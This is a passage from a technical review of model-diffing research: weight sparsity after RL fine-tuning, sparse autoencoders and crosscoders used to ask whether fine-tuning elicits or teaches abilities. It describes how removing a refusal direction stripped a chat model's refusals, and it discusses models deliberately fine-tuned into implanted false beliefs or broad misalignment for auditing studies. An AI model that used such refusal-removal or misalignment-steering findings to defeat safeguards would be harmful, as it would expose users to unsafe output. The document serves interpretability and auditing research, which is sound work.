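Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its stored values before and after fine-tuning differed by no more than $10^{-5}$. This tolerance doesn't affect the count for weights near 0.02, where the gap between neighboring stored values is 12 times the tolerance. But a weight of 0.0001 can move by 20 stored values, a change of nearly 10%, and still count as unchanged.

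The paper's appendix shows how much the choice of tolerance can matter. Tightening it to $10^{-8}$, which is close to requiring exact equality, lowered sparsity from 96.0% to 71.8% in the model where it had been highest. Sparsity fell from 80.8% to 52.5% in a maths model trained by RL, but barely changed in another, from 68.5% to 68.1%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, proposed a test that scales with the weight. They count a weight as unchanged if

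$$|\hat w-w|\le 0.001\cdot\max(|w|,|\hat w|)$$

where $w$ and $\hat w$ are its values before and after fine-tuning. Two different bfloat16 values always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so a weight passes this test only if its stored value is exactly the same. Zhu and colleagues say that a fixed tolerance can err in either direction. However, their example of understated sparsity uses numbers such as 1024.001, which bfloat16 can't store. For stored weights, a fixed tolerance can only overstate sparsity.

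With the corrected test, sparsity was between 36% and 92% after RL and between 0.6% and 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. RL still changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but many more than in the earlier figures. Part of the drop in sparsity may come from the choice of models, since Zhu and colleagues mostly examined newer ones.

*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the fixed tolerance, also includes two of those models. Both were trained with RL from the same base model, which has 1.5 billion weights.

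| Model | Fixed tolerance (Wu and colleagues) | Corrected test (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (maths) | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder (programming) | 70.3% | 45.5% |

The tolerance probably can't explain the whole gap of about 24 points. It affects only weights smaller than about 0.002, and when Miahi and Belilovsky measured another Qwen model of this size, only 5% of its weights were below 0.0016. Perhaps the two teams also converted or loaded the files differently. Whatever the cause, published sparsity figures for the same model can differ by more than 20 points.

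Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate to test whether rounding was hiding changes. They report that the sparsity largely disappeared, but give no figures. *RL's Razor* found that training in 32 bits also removes the sparsity.

### Where the visible changes land

Zhu and colleagues compared which weights changed in five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In the layer they examined, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changed weights also formed stripes along the rows or columns of the attention matrices.

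They explain this pattern in three stages. First, each RL step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, because the method either applies a KL penalty or clips large changes. If the KL divergence between the outputs before and after a step is at most $K$, and the outputs' sensitivity to every direction of the step is at least $\mu$, then the size of the update is at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$.

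Second, a small update can't do much to the strongest directions of a weight matrix. If $\theta$ is the largest angle by which the $k$ strongest directions turn, then

$$\sin\theta\le\frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the $k$-th direction. Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure of the pretrained network steers RL away from these principal directions and toward ones where weights can move without disturbing the outputs much. Third, rounding hides the smallest changes, so the update looks sparse.

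These bounds limit how far a step can go but don't determine its direction, and they would apply equally to a supervised step of the same size. The claim about steering therefore depends on the experiments.

One experiment compares the strongest directions before and after fine-tuning. If the columns of $U_0$ and $U_+$ are the $k$ strongest output directions of the two matrices, the principal angles between them are given by

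$$\cos\theta_i=\sigma_i(U_0^\top U_+)$$

An angle of zero means that the two models share that direction, and 90 degrees means that the fine-tuned model has a direction at right angles to all of the base model's top $k$. A second measure, spectral drift, compares the strengths themselves:

$$\text{drift}=\frac{\|\sigma(W_+)-\sigma(W_0)\|_2}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|_2}$$

RL left the strengths almost unchanged and turned the directions only a little, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The same difference appeared when a 14-billion-weight model was trained by each method and the two versions had similar accuracy in maths. The strengths and directions also changed little in RL-trained models that search the web, use tools or follow instructions.

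But spectral drift cannot exceed the relative weight distance, according to a theorem that Zhu and colleagues quote, so an update of 0.1% can cause a drift of at most 0.1%. A low learning rate could therefore produce low drift without any steering. A fair test would compare RL and supervised updates of equal size.

Zhu and colleagues also rebuilt each matrix from its strongest directions alone and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RL changed the stored values of fewer principal weights than chance would predict, and of more weights that were small in the original matrix. Rounding would produce both effects if principal weights tend to be large, because a large weight has to move further before its stored value changes.

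### Rotating the weights without changing the model

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the base model's structure determines where the weights change. They altered that structure in two layers of a 4-billion-weight model. In each attention block, one matrix produces vectors and another processes them. They rotated the output of the first matrix and adjusted the second to cancel the rotation. In one of the layers, they also shuffled the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the block. The model still computed exactly the same function, but with different numbers in its matrices.

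They then trained the altered model by RL and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

This shows that the positions of the changed weights depend on how the base model's weights are arranged, but not why. The weight at a given position may be 0.0001 before the rotation and 0.02 afterward, so rounding may hide a change that would have been visible before. Even if RL altered the layer's computation in the same way, the changes would therefore appear in different positions. Rotating the new update back before comparing it with the old one would have distinguished this case from one in which RL altered the computation differently.

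The experiment also illustrates that sparsity has a general weakness, since it can change under rotation. An update that touches few weights generally touches many after we rotate it, even when the two versions of the model compute the same thing. CKA has the opposite problem, because it ignores rotations and so can miss real changes.

Zhu and colleagues got more direct evidence by choosing in advance which weights RL could change. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model several times and measured its average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

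| Weights that could change | Share of weights | Accuracy after 320 steps | Accuracy after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training the principal weights gave the worst results, as their account predicts. Rounding may contribute here too, because updates to large weights take longer to reach the 16-bit copy that the model computes with. Training the small weights worked nearly as well as training the larger set that includes them, and slightly better after 320 training steps, so a weight's size may matter more than whether it is principal.

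However, the differences are only a few points. Training only a random selection of weights came within about two points of full training, so weights other than those RL visibly changes in full training could also have stored the improvement.

### Near-policy data, pretrained structure or low learning rates

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparsity mainly to near-policy data, meaning text the model would be likely to write itself. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged in one case and 69.4% in another, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. So the choice between RL and supervised fine-tuning does not by itself determine how sparse the update is.

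These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data, though. Several involve published models, and Mukherjee and colleagues note that exact training settings weren't always available. The runs may have differed in learning rate and training length as well as in data.

They suggest that a model needs little updating when it already gives the training text a high probability. With Adam, small gradients alone wouldn't keep the updates small, because the optimizer divides out their size. Unfamiliar text could still change more weights if its gradients push each weight more consistently in one direction, so that more weights cross a rounding boundary.

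Miahi and Belilovsky trained a model on answers written by versions of it up to 31 steps older, and sparsity per step stayed above 98.5%. This doesn't rule out the near-policy explanation, because a model changes little in 31 steps at such a low learning rate, so the answers were still close to what it would have written.

Zhu and colleagues object that rounding alone can't explain sparsity, since the optimizer keeps 32-bit values in which tiny steps accumulate. Steps that consistently point the same way do add up over a long run, but at low learning rates, steps that partly cancel may not add up to half the gap between adjacent rounded values before training ends. Miahi and Belilovsky found that RL became unstable at learning rates above about $5\times10^{-6}$, which explains why developers keep them low enough for rounding to hide so much of the change.

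Low learning rates and rounding are the best-supported explanation for why so many weights look unchanged, since sparsity mostly disappears when researchers raise the learning rate or the precision. The structure of the base model clearly affects which weights change, though perhaps mostly through the weights' sizes. The training data may affect both how many weights change and which ones. The evidence still lacks an experiment that keeps the base model, optimizer, learning rate and number of steps the same and varies only how familiar the training text is to the model.

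### Sparsity falls with training, but accuracy need not rise

Wu and colleagues followed two models, with 1 and 4 billion weights, through RL training. In both, sparsity gradually fell as more weights changed, but accuracy went up and down, so sparsity may not track learning. Mukherjee and colleagues had also seen sparsity decline during a maths run, levelling off at around 80%.

We would expect this if weights simply had more time to cross rounding boundaries. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of what a model has learned, but we see no reason in these runs to think the extra changed weights represent extra skill.

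Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether sparse updates make models easier to merge by averaging or adding their updates. They expected few conflicts, but merging two RL-trained models hurt performance on school-level maths problems, while merging two supervised models helped. In the pairs of RL-trained maths models they compared, the updates were nearly at right angles to each other in almost every layer.

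They interpret this as a sign that RL finds a different shortcut each time. But random movement would give the same result, because two random updates with billions of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. The part of each update that improves the model's maths might be similar in both runs but too small to affect the angle. This would also fit the earlier finding that different runs change many of the same weights, since the same small weights can cross rounding boundaries most easily in each run even if they move in unrelated directions.

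Wu and colleagues' figures also include a supervised model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and an RL-trained model with only 46.5% unchanged. The two had different base models, but a researcher who inferred the training method from sparsity would have mistaken each for the other. Sparsity is even less reliable as a sign of elicitation.

### What sparsity can say about elicitation

None of these studies compared elicitation with new learning under the same settings, so they don't provide a likelihood ratio for a sparse update. Both kinds of training could easily produce a sparse update at a low learning rate, and both could produce a dense update at a higher rate.

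Even with all the settings matched, sparsity would mostly show how many weights moved more than half the gap between neighboring stored values. This makes it a coarse measure of weight distance, with a threshold that depends on the weight's size. If the developer kept the 32-bit weights, they would give the same information in more detail.

The best case for using sparsity as evidence of elicitation comes from Mukherjee and colleagues' near-policy explanation. When a model trains on its own correct answers, it practises something it can already sometimes do, which is close to the definition of elicitation. If such training reliably produced sparse updates and unfamiliar text reliably produced dense ones, sparsity would be some evidence of which kind of training had taken place. But anyone who ran the training already knows where the text came from, which is better evidence than a count of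 changed weights. Sparsity would be most useful to an outsider who has only the two sets of weights, but outsiders usually don't know the learning rate either.

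## Comparing internal features and circuits

Model diffing compares the features and circuits of the base and fine-tuned models to try to find out what the changed weights do, which a count of those weights can't show. This comparison should bear more directly on elicitation than any distance measure does, because a skill the base model already had should rely on features and circuits that were already there. But researchers first need a way to list a model's features, and what they find depends heavily on the tool they use.

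### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a list of neurons is a poor list of features. The usual explanation is that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions and stores them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to find these directions from the activations of one layer.

Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations:

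$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the $b$'s are constant offsets. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a dictionary feature, and $z_j$ is how strongly it is active on this input. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

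The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, so the solutions with the lowest loss reconstruct each vector from only a few features. People can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, such as Python code or apologies. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

Dictionaries can be very large. Google's dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model whose layers have 1,152 dimensions, contain up to 262,144 features.

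### One dictionary for both models

The simplest comparison is to train a dictionary on the base model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. Galichin and colleagues did this for six base models and their chat versions, at three depths in each, with dictionaries of 65,536 features. They measured the share of activation variance that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Switching from web text to chat conversations raised this share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, even with a quarter as much training text.

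Earlier researchers had attributed such results to the two models having very similar activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues examined the tokens where the activations were less similar, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These tokens made up roughly 13% to 17% of the text. On them, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the features stay the same but fire on different inputs.

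Galichin and colleagues examined refusal more closely in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier research had shown that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. They selected the 64 features in the base model's dictionary that the chat model activated most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible. The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it accounts for only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. Even so, removing it from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%. Removing the true direction had about the same effect. Adding the combination made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless prompts.

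They repeated the procedure with the 64 features that the *base* model activated most on harmful instructions. Only five of these were also in the original set, and adding the combination of all 64 almost never produced a refusal.

This is good causal evidence that features from the base model's dictionary take part in refusal after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the base model could already refuse. Refusal also requires a connection between harmful instructions and those features, and the small overlap between the two lists suggests that fine-tuning supplied much of it.

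*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* also applies base-model dictionaries to a fine-tuned model, but emphasises how much changes. The study fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, an instruction-tuned model, on four tasks. Here are the cosine similarities before and after fine-tuning at layer 22, the deepest layer it examined:

| Task | Activations | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
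| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI) | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School-level maths (GSM8K) | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The figure of 0.557 comes from the results table. The introduction gives 0.509 for the same task and layer, perhaps from a dictionary of a different size.

The two columns differ sharply, but both need careful interpretation. A cosine of 0.96 is a larger change in the activations than it may seem, because it corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees. At that angle, the fine-tuned activation's component perpendicular to the original activation is 29% as long as its component along it.

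The feature scores, on the other hand, can exaggerate a change. These dictionaries set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, so if the threshold is 5, a feature that falls from 5.1 to 4.9 is recorded as zero. Random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change would therefore also lower the feature similarity, and the study doesn't measure by how much. It also reports no task accuracy, so we can't relate the drop in similarity to anything the models learned.

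Its account of which features changed is based on small numbers. For each direction it flagged as unusual, the study collected the ten features that switched on or off most often. After training on sentence pairs, a task that involves no code, 40% of the most disrupted features at layer 22 were related to computer code. The study flagged only one direction there, so 40% means four features. It also concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network, because it counted 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. With ten features per direction, these counts only mean that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

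### What a base model's dictionary can't name

The Gemma 3 results would also fit Galichin and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning only recombines old concepts, since the same features could be firing on different inputs, but neither experiment could easily have shown anything else.

A dictionary trained on the base model has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning creates, so it can only approximate the feature with old entries or leave it in the reconstruction error. It can often approximate the feature because a dictionary with far more entries than the layer has dimensions can reproduce practically any vector if enough entries are active. The fine-tuned model may therefore have new features even when the old ones describe its activations well.

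Reconstruction error, like CKA, is also not very sensitive to small new features. Suppose a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, and fine-tuning adds a feature that accounts for 1% of the variance. If the dictionary misses this feature, the unexplained share rises to about 21%, a relative increase of only 5%. An increase of 2% to 3% therefore doesn't rule out small new features.

Galichin and colleagues also measured the dictionary's error on the tokens where base and chat activations differed most. The squared error was 30% to 70% of the squared distance between the two activations. Much of that error is probably ordinary imprecision unrelated to fine-tuning, but it is large enough to hide part of what fine-tuning changed.

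A second problem, which even a perfect dictionary wouldn't solve, is that a new combination of old features may itself be a new skill. Before fine-tuning, the insurance model of Dennis and colleagues presumably had features for customers, claims and missing documents, but hadn't learned the procedure. If fine-tuning taught it to activate the right old features in order, a base dictionary would describe the result perfectly even though the procedure was new. Preserved features are evidence about which features a model computes with, but most skills worth testing for depend on how the model uses them.

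Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, argues the opposite, that fine-tuning adds new directions. He fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with LoRA on 10,000 instruction-response pairs, using four ranks. At six layers, he subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained new dictionaries on the differences. The new features barely resembled those in the base model's dictionary. The average cosine similarity between a new feature and its closest match was about 0.071, which he describes as slightly above the roughly zero expected for random directions.

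Two random directions have an expected cosine of zero, but each new feature had 16,384 candidates to match, and the best match among that many random candidates in 3,584 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.067. Prasanth K's median of about 0.066 is what random directions would give. The features could be new, but they could also be entries that started out random and that training hardly moved. The subspaces he compared met at an average angle of 74 degrees, and random subspaces of the same size would meet at about 77, so that result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

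He also found that the base dictionary reconstructed the differences worse than an output of zero would have. This is partly because the dictionary was trained on whole activations, which look quite unlike the differences between them. Applying the dictionary to differences between the base model's own activations on pairs of inputs would show how much of the failure is due to fine-tuning.

### Crosscoders

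A dictionary that covers both models avoids some of these difficulties. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder for this purpose in 2024. It learns a single list of features from both models at once, and each feature has one activation $f_j(x)$ on input $x$ but a separate output direction for each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=b^{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=b^{\text{chat}}+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

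The original version minimises the reconstruction error in both models plus an L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal L=\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|_2^2+\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2+\mu\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\big)$$

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its direction for the base model should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore sort the features by the lengths of their two directions, using a score called the relative norm difference (also known as the decoder-norm ratio):

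$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2\big)}\right)$$

A score from 0 to 0.1 makes a feature base-only, 0.4 to 0.6 makes it shared, and 0.9 to 1 makes it chat-only. For example:

| Length in base model | Length in chat model | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | Base-only |
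| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.55 | Shared |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.85 | None |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.975 | Chat-only |

In practice, the scores cluster neatly around 0, 0.5 and 1. This does not by itself show that the chat-only cluster contains the concepts that fine-tuning taught the model.

### How shared features come to look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that much of this pattern comes from the L1 penalty. They identified two ways a feature that exists in both models can be mislabelled as chat-only.

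They call one of them *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length $c$ to the base model's activations, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length $s$. With everything else fixed, the loss is $(c-s)^2+\mu s$, which is lowest at $s=c-\mu/2$, or at zero if $c$ is smaller than $\mu/2$. With $\mu=1$, a feature of length 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets reconstructed lengths of 0.5 and 0. Its score is then exactly 1, which labels it chat-only, even though the base model represents it at 40% of its strength in the chat model.

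The other is *latent decoupling*. When both models represent a concept, the crosscoder can use one shared feature for it, or a chat-only feature for the chat model and different features for the base model. The penalty for one shared feature is $f(\|d^{\text{base}}\|+\|d^{\text{chat}}\|)$. The penalty for a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that fire together is $f\|d^{\text{base}}\|+f\|d^{\text{chat}}\|$, which is the same, so the loss doesn't favour the shared feature even though it is the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

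To catch both errors, they test how much of a supposedly chat-only feature the base model's activations contain. For each feature, they find the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

They do the same for the chat activations and divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They then repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations, the crosscoder's reconstruction and its reconstruction error. If the feature appears in the error for the base model, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other features represent it instead, which is decoupling. A feature passes if the ratio is below 0.2 for the reconstruction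 errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

An L1 crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version labelled 3,176 features chat-only, but most of them failed the test.

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of inputs. This removes the pressure that shrinks weak directions to zero. It also discourages duplicates, because two features that represent one concept use up two of the limited places. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer features chat-only, but most of them passed. For a fair comparison, they took its 3,176 highest-scoring features, and more of these passed than in the L1 crosscoder, however strict the cut-offs were.

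They also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They ran the base model up to the middle layer, added selected features to its activations using the features' chat directions, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting output probabilities and the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens they measured in a response, adding the higher-scoring half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features reduced this divergence by 50%, while adding the lower-scoring half reduced it by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the highest-scoring features did no better than the rest.

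Many of the chat-only features have clear meanings. One fires when the user states something false, another when the user asks about the model's own feelings, and several respond to different kinds of requests the model should refuse. About 40% fire mainly on the special tokens that mark where a user's message or a model's response begins and ends. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone did at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features.

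So the crosscoder finds real differences between the two models, but not all of them. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. Anything fine-tuning taught could be in the unreconstructed part and appear in neither list.

Minder and colleagues also say that they can't distinguish a feature the model learned during chat training from an old feature that now fires on different inputs. This is because a crosscoder feature has a single activation for both models. Suppose the base model already has a direction for apologies, and after fine-tuning the chat model also activates it on harmful requests. The crosscoder can't represent this change with its existing apology feature, which would then fire on harmful requests in the base model too. It needs another feature that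 fires on harmful requests, points in the apology direction for the chat model and has zero length for the base model. That feature will be labeled chat-only even though the base model already had the apology direction.

This removes most of the apparent conflict with Galichin and colleagues. The same change can count as drift when measured with a base model's dictionary and as a chat-only feature when measured with a crosscoder. A useful next step would be to check whether the base model already uses each chat-only feature's direction on other inputs. This would separate old directions that new inputs activate from directions the base model never used, though an old direction with a new trigger could still be part of a new skill.

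### Finding small changes after narrow fine-tuning

Chat training is broad. When fine-tuning is narrow, crosscoders often miss its effects, because features that rarely fire contribute little to the reconstruction error and lose their places to common features that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by making the crosscoder reconstruct the *difference* between the two models as well. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and add a term to the loss that only the other features can reduce:

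$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\Big\|(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}})-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{non-shared}}z_j\,(d_j^{\text{ft}}-d_j^{\text{base}})\Big\|_2^2$$

Each model also responds to a large set of general prompts, and both models then process both sets of responses. The responses differ in whatever way fine-tuning changed the models, which makes the change easier to detect.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have a specific quirk. Two had learned a false fact. One gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. The other six were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and became misaligned more generally. For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three features with the most unequal direction lengths and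 checked whether adding or subtracting them changed the relevant behaviour.

Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten models. An earlier method that also sets aside shared features succeeded in six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four or five. The BatchTopK count varies with the settings and between passages of the paper.

Kassem and colleagues included a control that many model-diffing studies lack. A method designed to find differences might report some where none exist, so they applied theirs to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a scale where 0.5 means a feature has equal length in both models, all the non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This shows that the method doesn't report false changes when there has been no fine-tuning, but testing whether the changes it finds are new knowledge would require a comparison with a model whose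 fine-tuning only brought out old abilities.

### Evidence that the base model already had the ability

The best evidence for elicitation comes from small models whose abilities the researchers controlled from the start. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), Jain and colleagues trained networks on synthetic tasks, so they knew what each one could do before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they trained simple classifiers on the activations to see whether the information behind an old ability was still there (probing), and they deleted selected components to see whether the old behaviour came back (pruning). Often the old ability was intact, and fine-tuning had only added a thin transformation on top that pruning could remove. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li,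 Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes this transformation as a lightweight wrapper over pretrained capabilities.

This experiment provides stronger evidence than the dictionary studies because it intervenes on the network and the researchers knew the right answer. It establishes that behaviour can change completely while the underlying ability remains. But recovering an old ability by removing the wrapper doesn't show that the wrapper contains nothing new, and fine-tuning can't wrap an ability the base model lacks. We also can't assume that thin wrappers are equally common in large language models.

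*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward and colleagues, 2025) studies models closer to current ones. Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they stop, question an earlier step and try another. Ward and colleagues found a direction in the activations of a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, that makes its reasoning-tuned version backtrack when added to that version's activations. Galichin and colleagues cite this as a case of fine-tuning that amplifies something already present.

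The base model already had the direction, but adding it to that model's activations did not produce backtracking. Fine-tuning must have changed how the later layers respond to the direction, which suggests that at least part of the mechanism using it was new. Whether the skill as a whole was latent is a separate question, and the answer would depend on how often the base model backtracks usefully when it gets many attempts.

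When Kassem and colleagues added the main misalignment feature to the base models, which hadn't had the harmful training, those models also gave harmful responses. The researchers infer that the base models were already capable of misalignment but normally didn't show it.

Their experiments with false facts show why this inference is weak. One model had learned from synthetic documents that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for a cake. Its base model rejected the claim, but endorsed it once Kassem and colleagues added the feature they had found. Another model had learned a falsehood about a vote on abortion in Kansas, and steering its base model likewise produced answers consistent with it. The added vector probably supplied some of the content or pushed the model toward agreeing, since it is unlikely that the base models had already learned these falsehoods.

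So steering can make a base model act like its fine-tuned version even when fine-tuning supplied the information. If steering works about as often for implanted facts as for latent abilities, its success gives us almost no evidence for elicitation. The steering direction by itself can also carry only part of what fine-tuning changed. For the model with a preference for cats, steering the base model produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

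### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning also affects how a model processes text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), also by Minder and others, shows this without any dictionary. The researchers subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of random text. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. An automated investigator could also work out the training topic by decoding the difference into related words and questioning the model.

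Kassem and colleagues saw similar effects with single features. When they added the abortion feature and asked general questions that didn't mention abortion, the model made claims about the vote in Kansas. For false facts and misalignment, their method identified the subject of fine-tuning about as well as the activation differences did, but it did less well for the preference for cats.

These traces can help an auditor find out what a model was trained on, but they don't show whether that content was new to the model. The false facts were almost certainly new to the models and the misaligned behaviour may not have been, yet both left readable traces. The second Minder paper reports that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removes the traces, so their strength depends on the training recipe as well as the content.

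### What changes most and what matters most

A component can change a lot during fine-tuning and still contribute little to the new behaviour. Li and colleagues tested how often this happens by measuring change and causal importance separately. They fully fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using two datasets for each task.

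To measure change, they compared how each attention head distributes its attention before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the result over each layer. To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching, which scores the connections (edges) between components. They ran the fine-tuned model on a normal input $x$ and on a corrupted version $x'$ that lacks the crucial words, for instance a review without its emotional adjectives. The score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

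$$S_{u\to v}=\Big|\,\mathbb E_x\big\langle\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal L(x),\;a_v(x)-a_v(x')\big\rangle\Big|$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one, and $a_v(x)-a_v(x')$ is the change that the corruption causes at $v$ through $u$. The product estimates how much the preference would fall if only this edge carried the corrupted signal. It saves testing every edge separately, but it is a straight-line approximation.

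They therefore checked the ranking by replacing the signals on the 400 highest-scoring edges with the corrupted ones. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The chosen edges clearly matter more, but replacing random edges does enough damage that the ranking doesn't cleanly separate the edges that matter from those that don't.

The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more widely. The layers that changed most were often not the layers that mattered most. CKA with the base model fell furthest in roughly the last tenth of the layers, much as in other studies. Li and colleagues describe the relationship between change and importance as weak, but they give no correlation coefficient.

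If this holds more generally, it undermines both inferences from the amount of change. A large change may be in layers that contribute little to the task, while the layers that contribute most may have changed only slightly. A small change in an important layer could be new learning or a small adjustment to a mechanism the base model already had.

The importance scores don't distinguish these possibilities, because they compare two inputs to the fine-tuned model and never involve the base model. To test the change itself, researchers could run both models on the same input and replace one component's output in the fine-tuned model with the base model's. If the new skill disappears, it depends on what fine-tuning did to that component or to the ones before it. If the skill remains, that component's change wasn't necessary. Minder and colleagues' experiment with chat-only features is this kind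 of test.

Li and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on one task usually got worse at a different kind of task, and the decline tended to be larger when the two tasks relied on more of the same edges. When they froze the components that both tasks used and fine-tuned the rest, performance on the other task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning, which is causal evidence that changing shared components contributes to forgetting. A better test of new learning would be whether the model can still learn the fine-tuning task as well with those components frozen, because that would show whether it needed to change them.

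Circuit studies that count components and connections have the same problem as dictionaries. The changed connections that Wang and colleagues found in Pythia are the circuit version of recombined features, and they could equally reflect a network learning to add or starting to use an addition circuit it already had. Replacing the new connections with the old ones would show whether the gain in accuracy depends on the change. A separate test of the base model would be needed to show whether the ability was already there.

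## How a network can learn something new while barely changing

A small change is evidence for elicitation only if new learning rarely produces a change that small. CKA can miss a small new feature, as the two-feature example showed. A network can also learn something new without forming any new features, while its weights barely change.

### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, studied training in which a network's error falls a long way while its weights hardly move. They call this lazy training. It occurs when the network behaves like its *linearized model*, which assumes that the output changes in proportion to the weights:

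$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the list of starting weights, and the gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ lists how strongly each weight affects the output on input $x$. The linearized model uses the gradient's entries as fixed features and learns only how to combine them. Its output can still depend on the input in complicated ways, because the gradient can.

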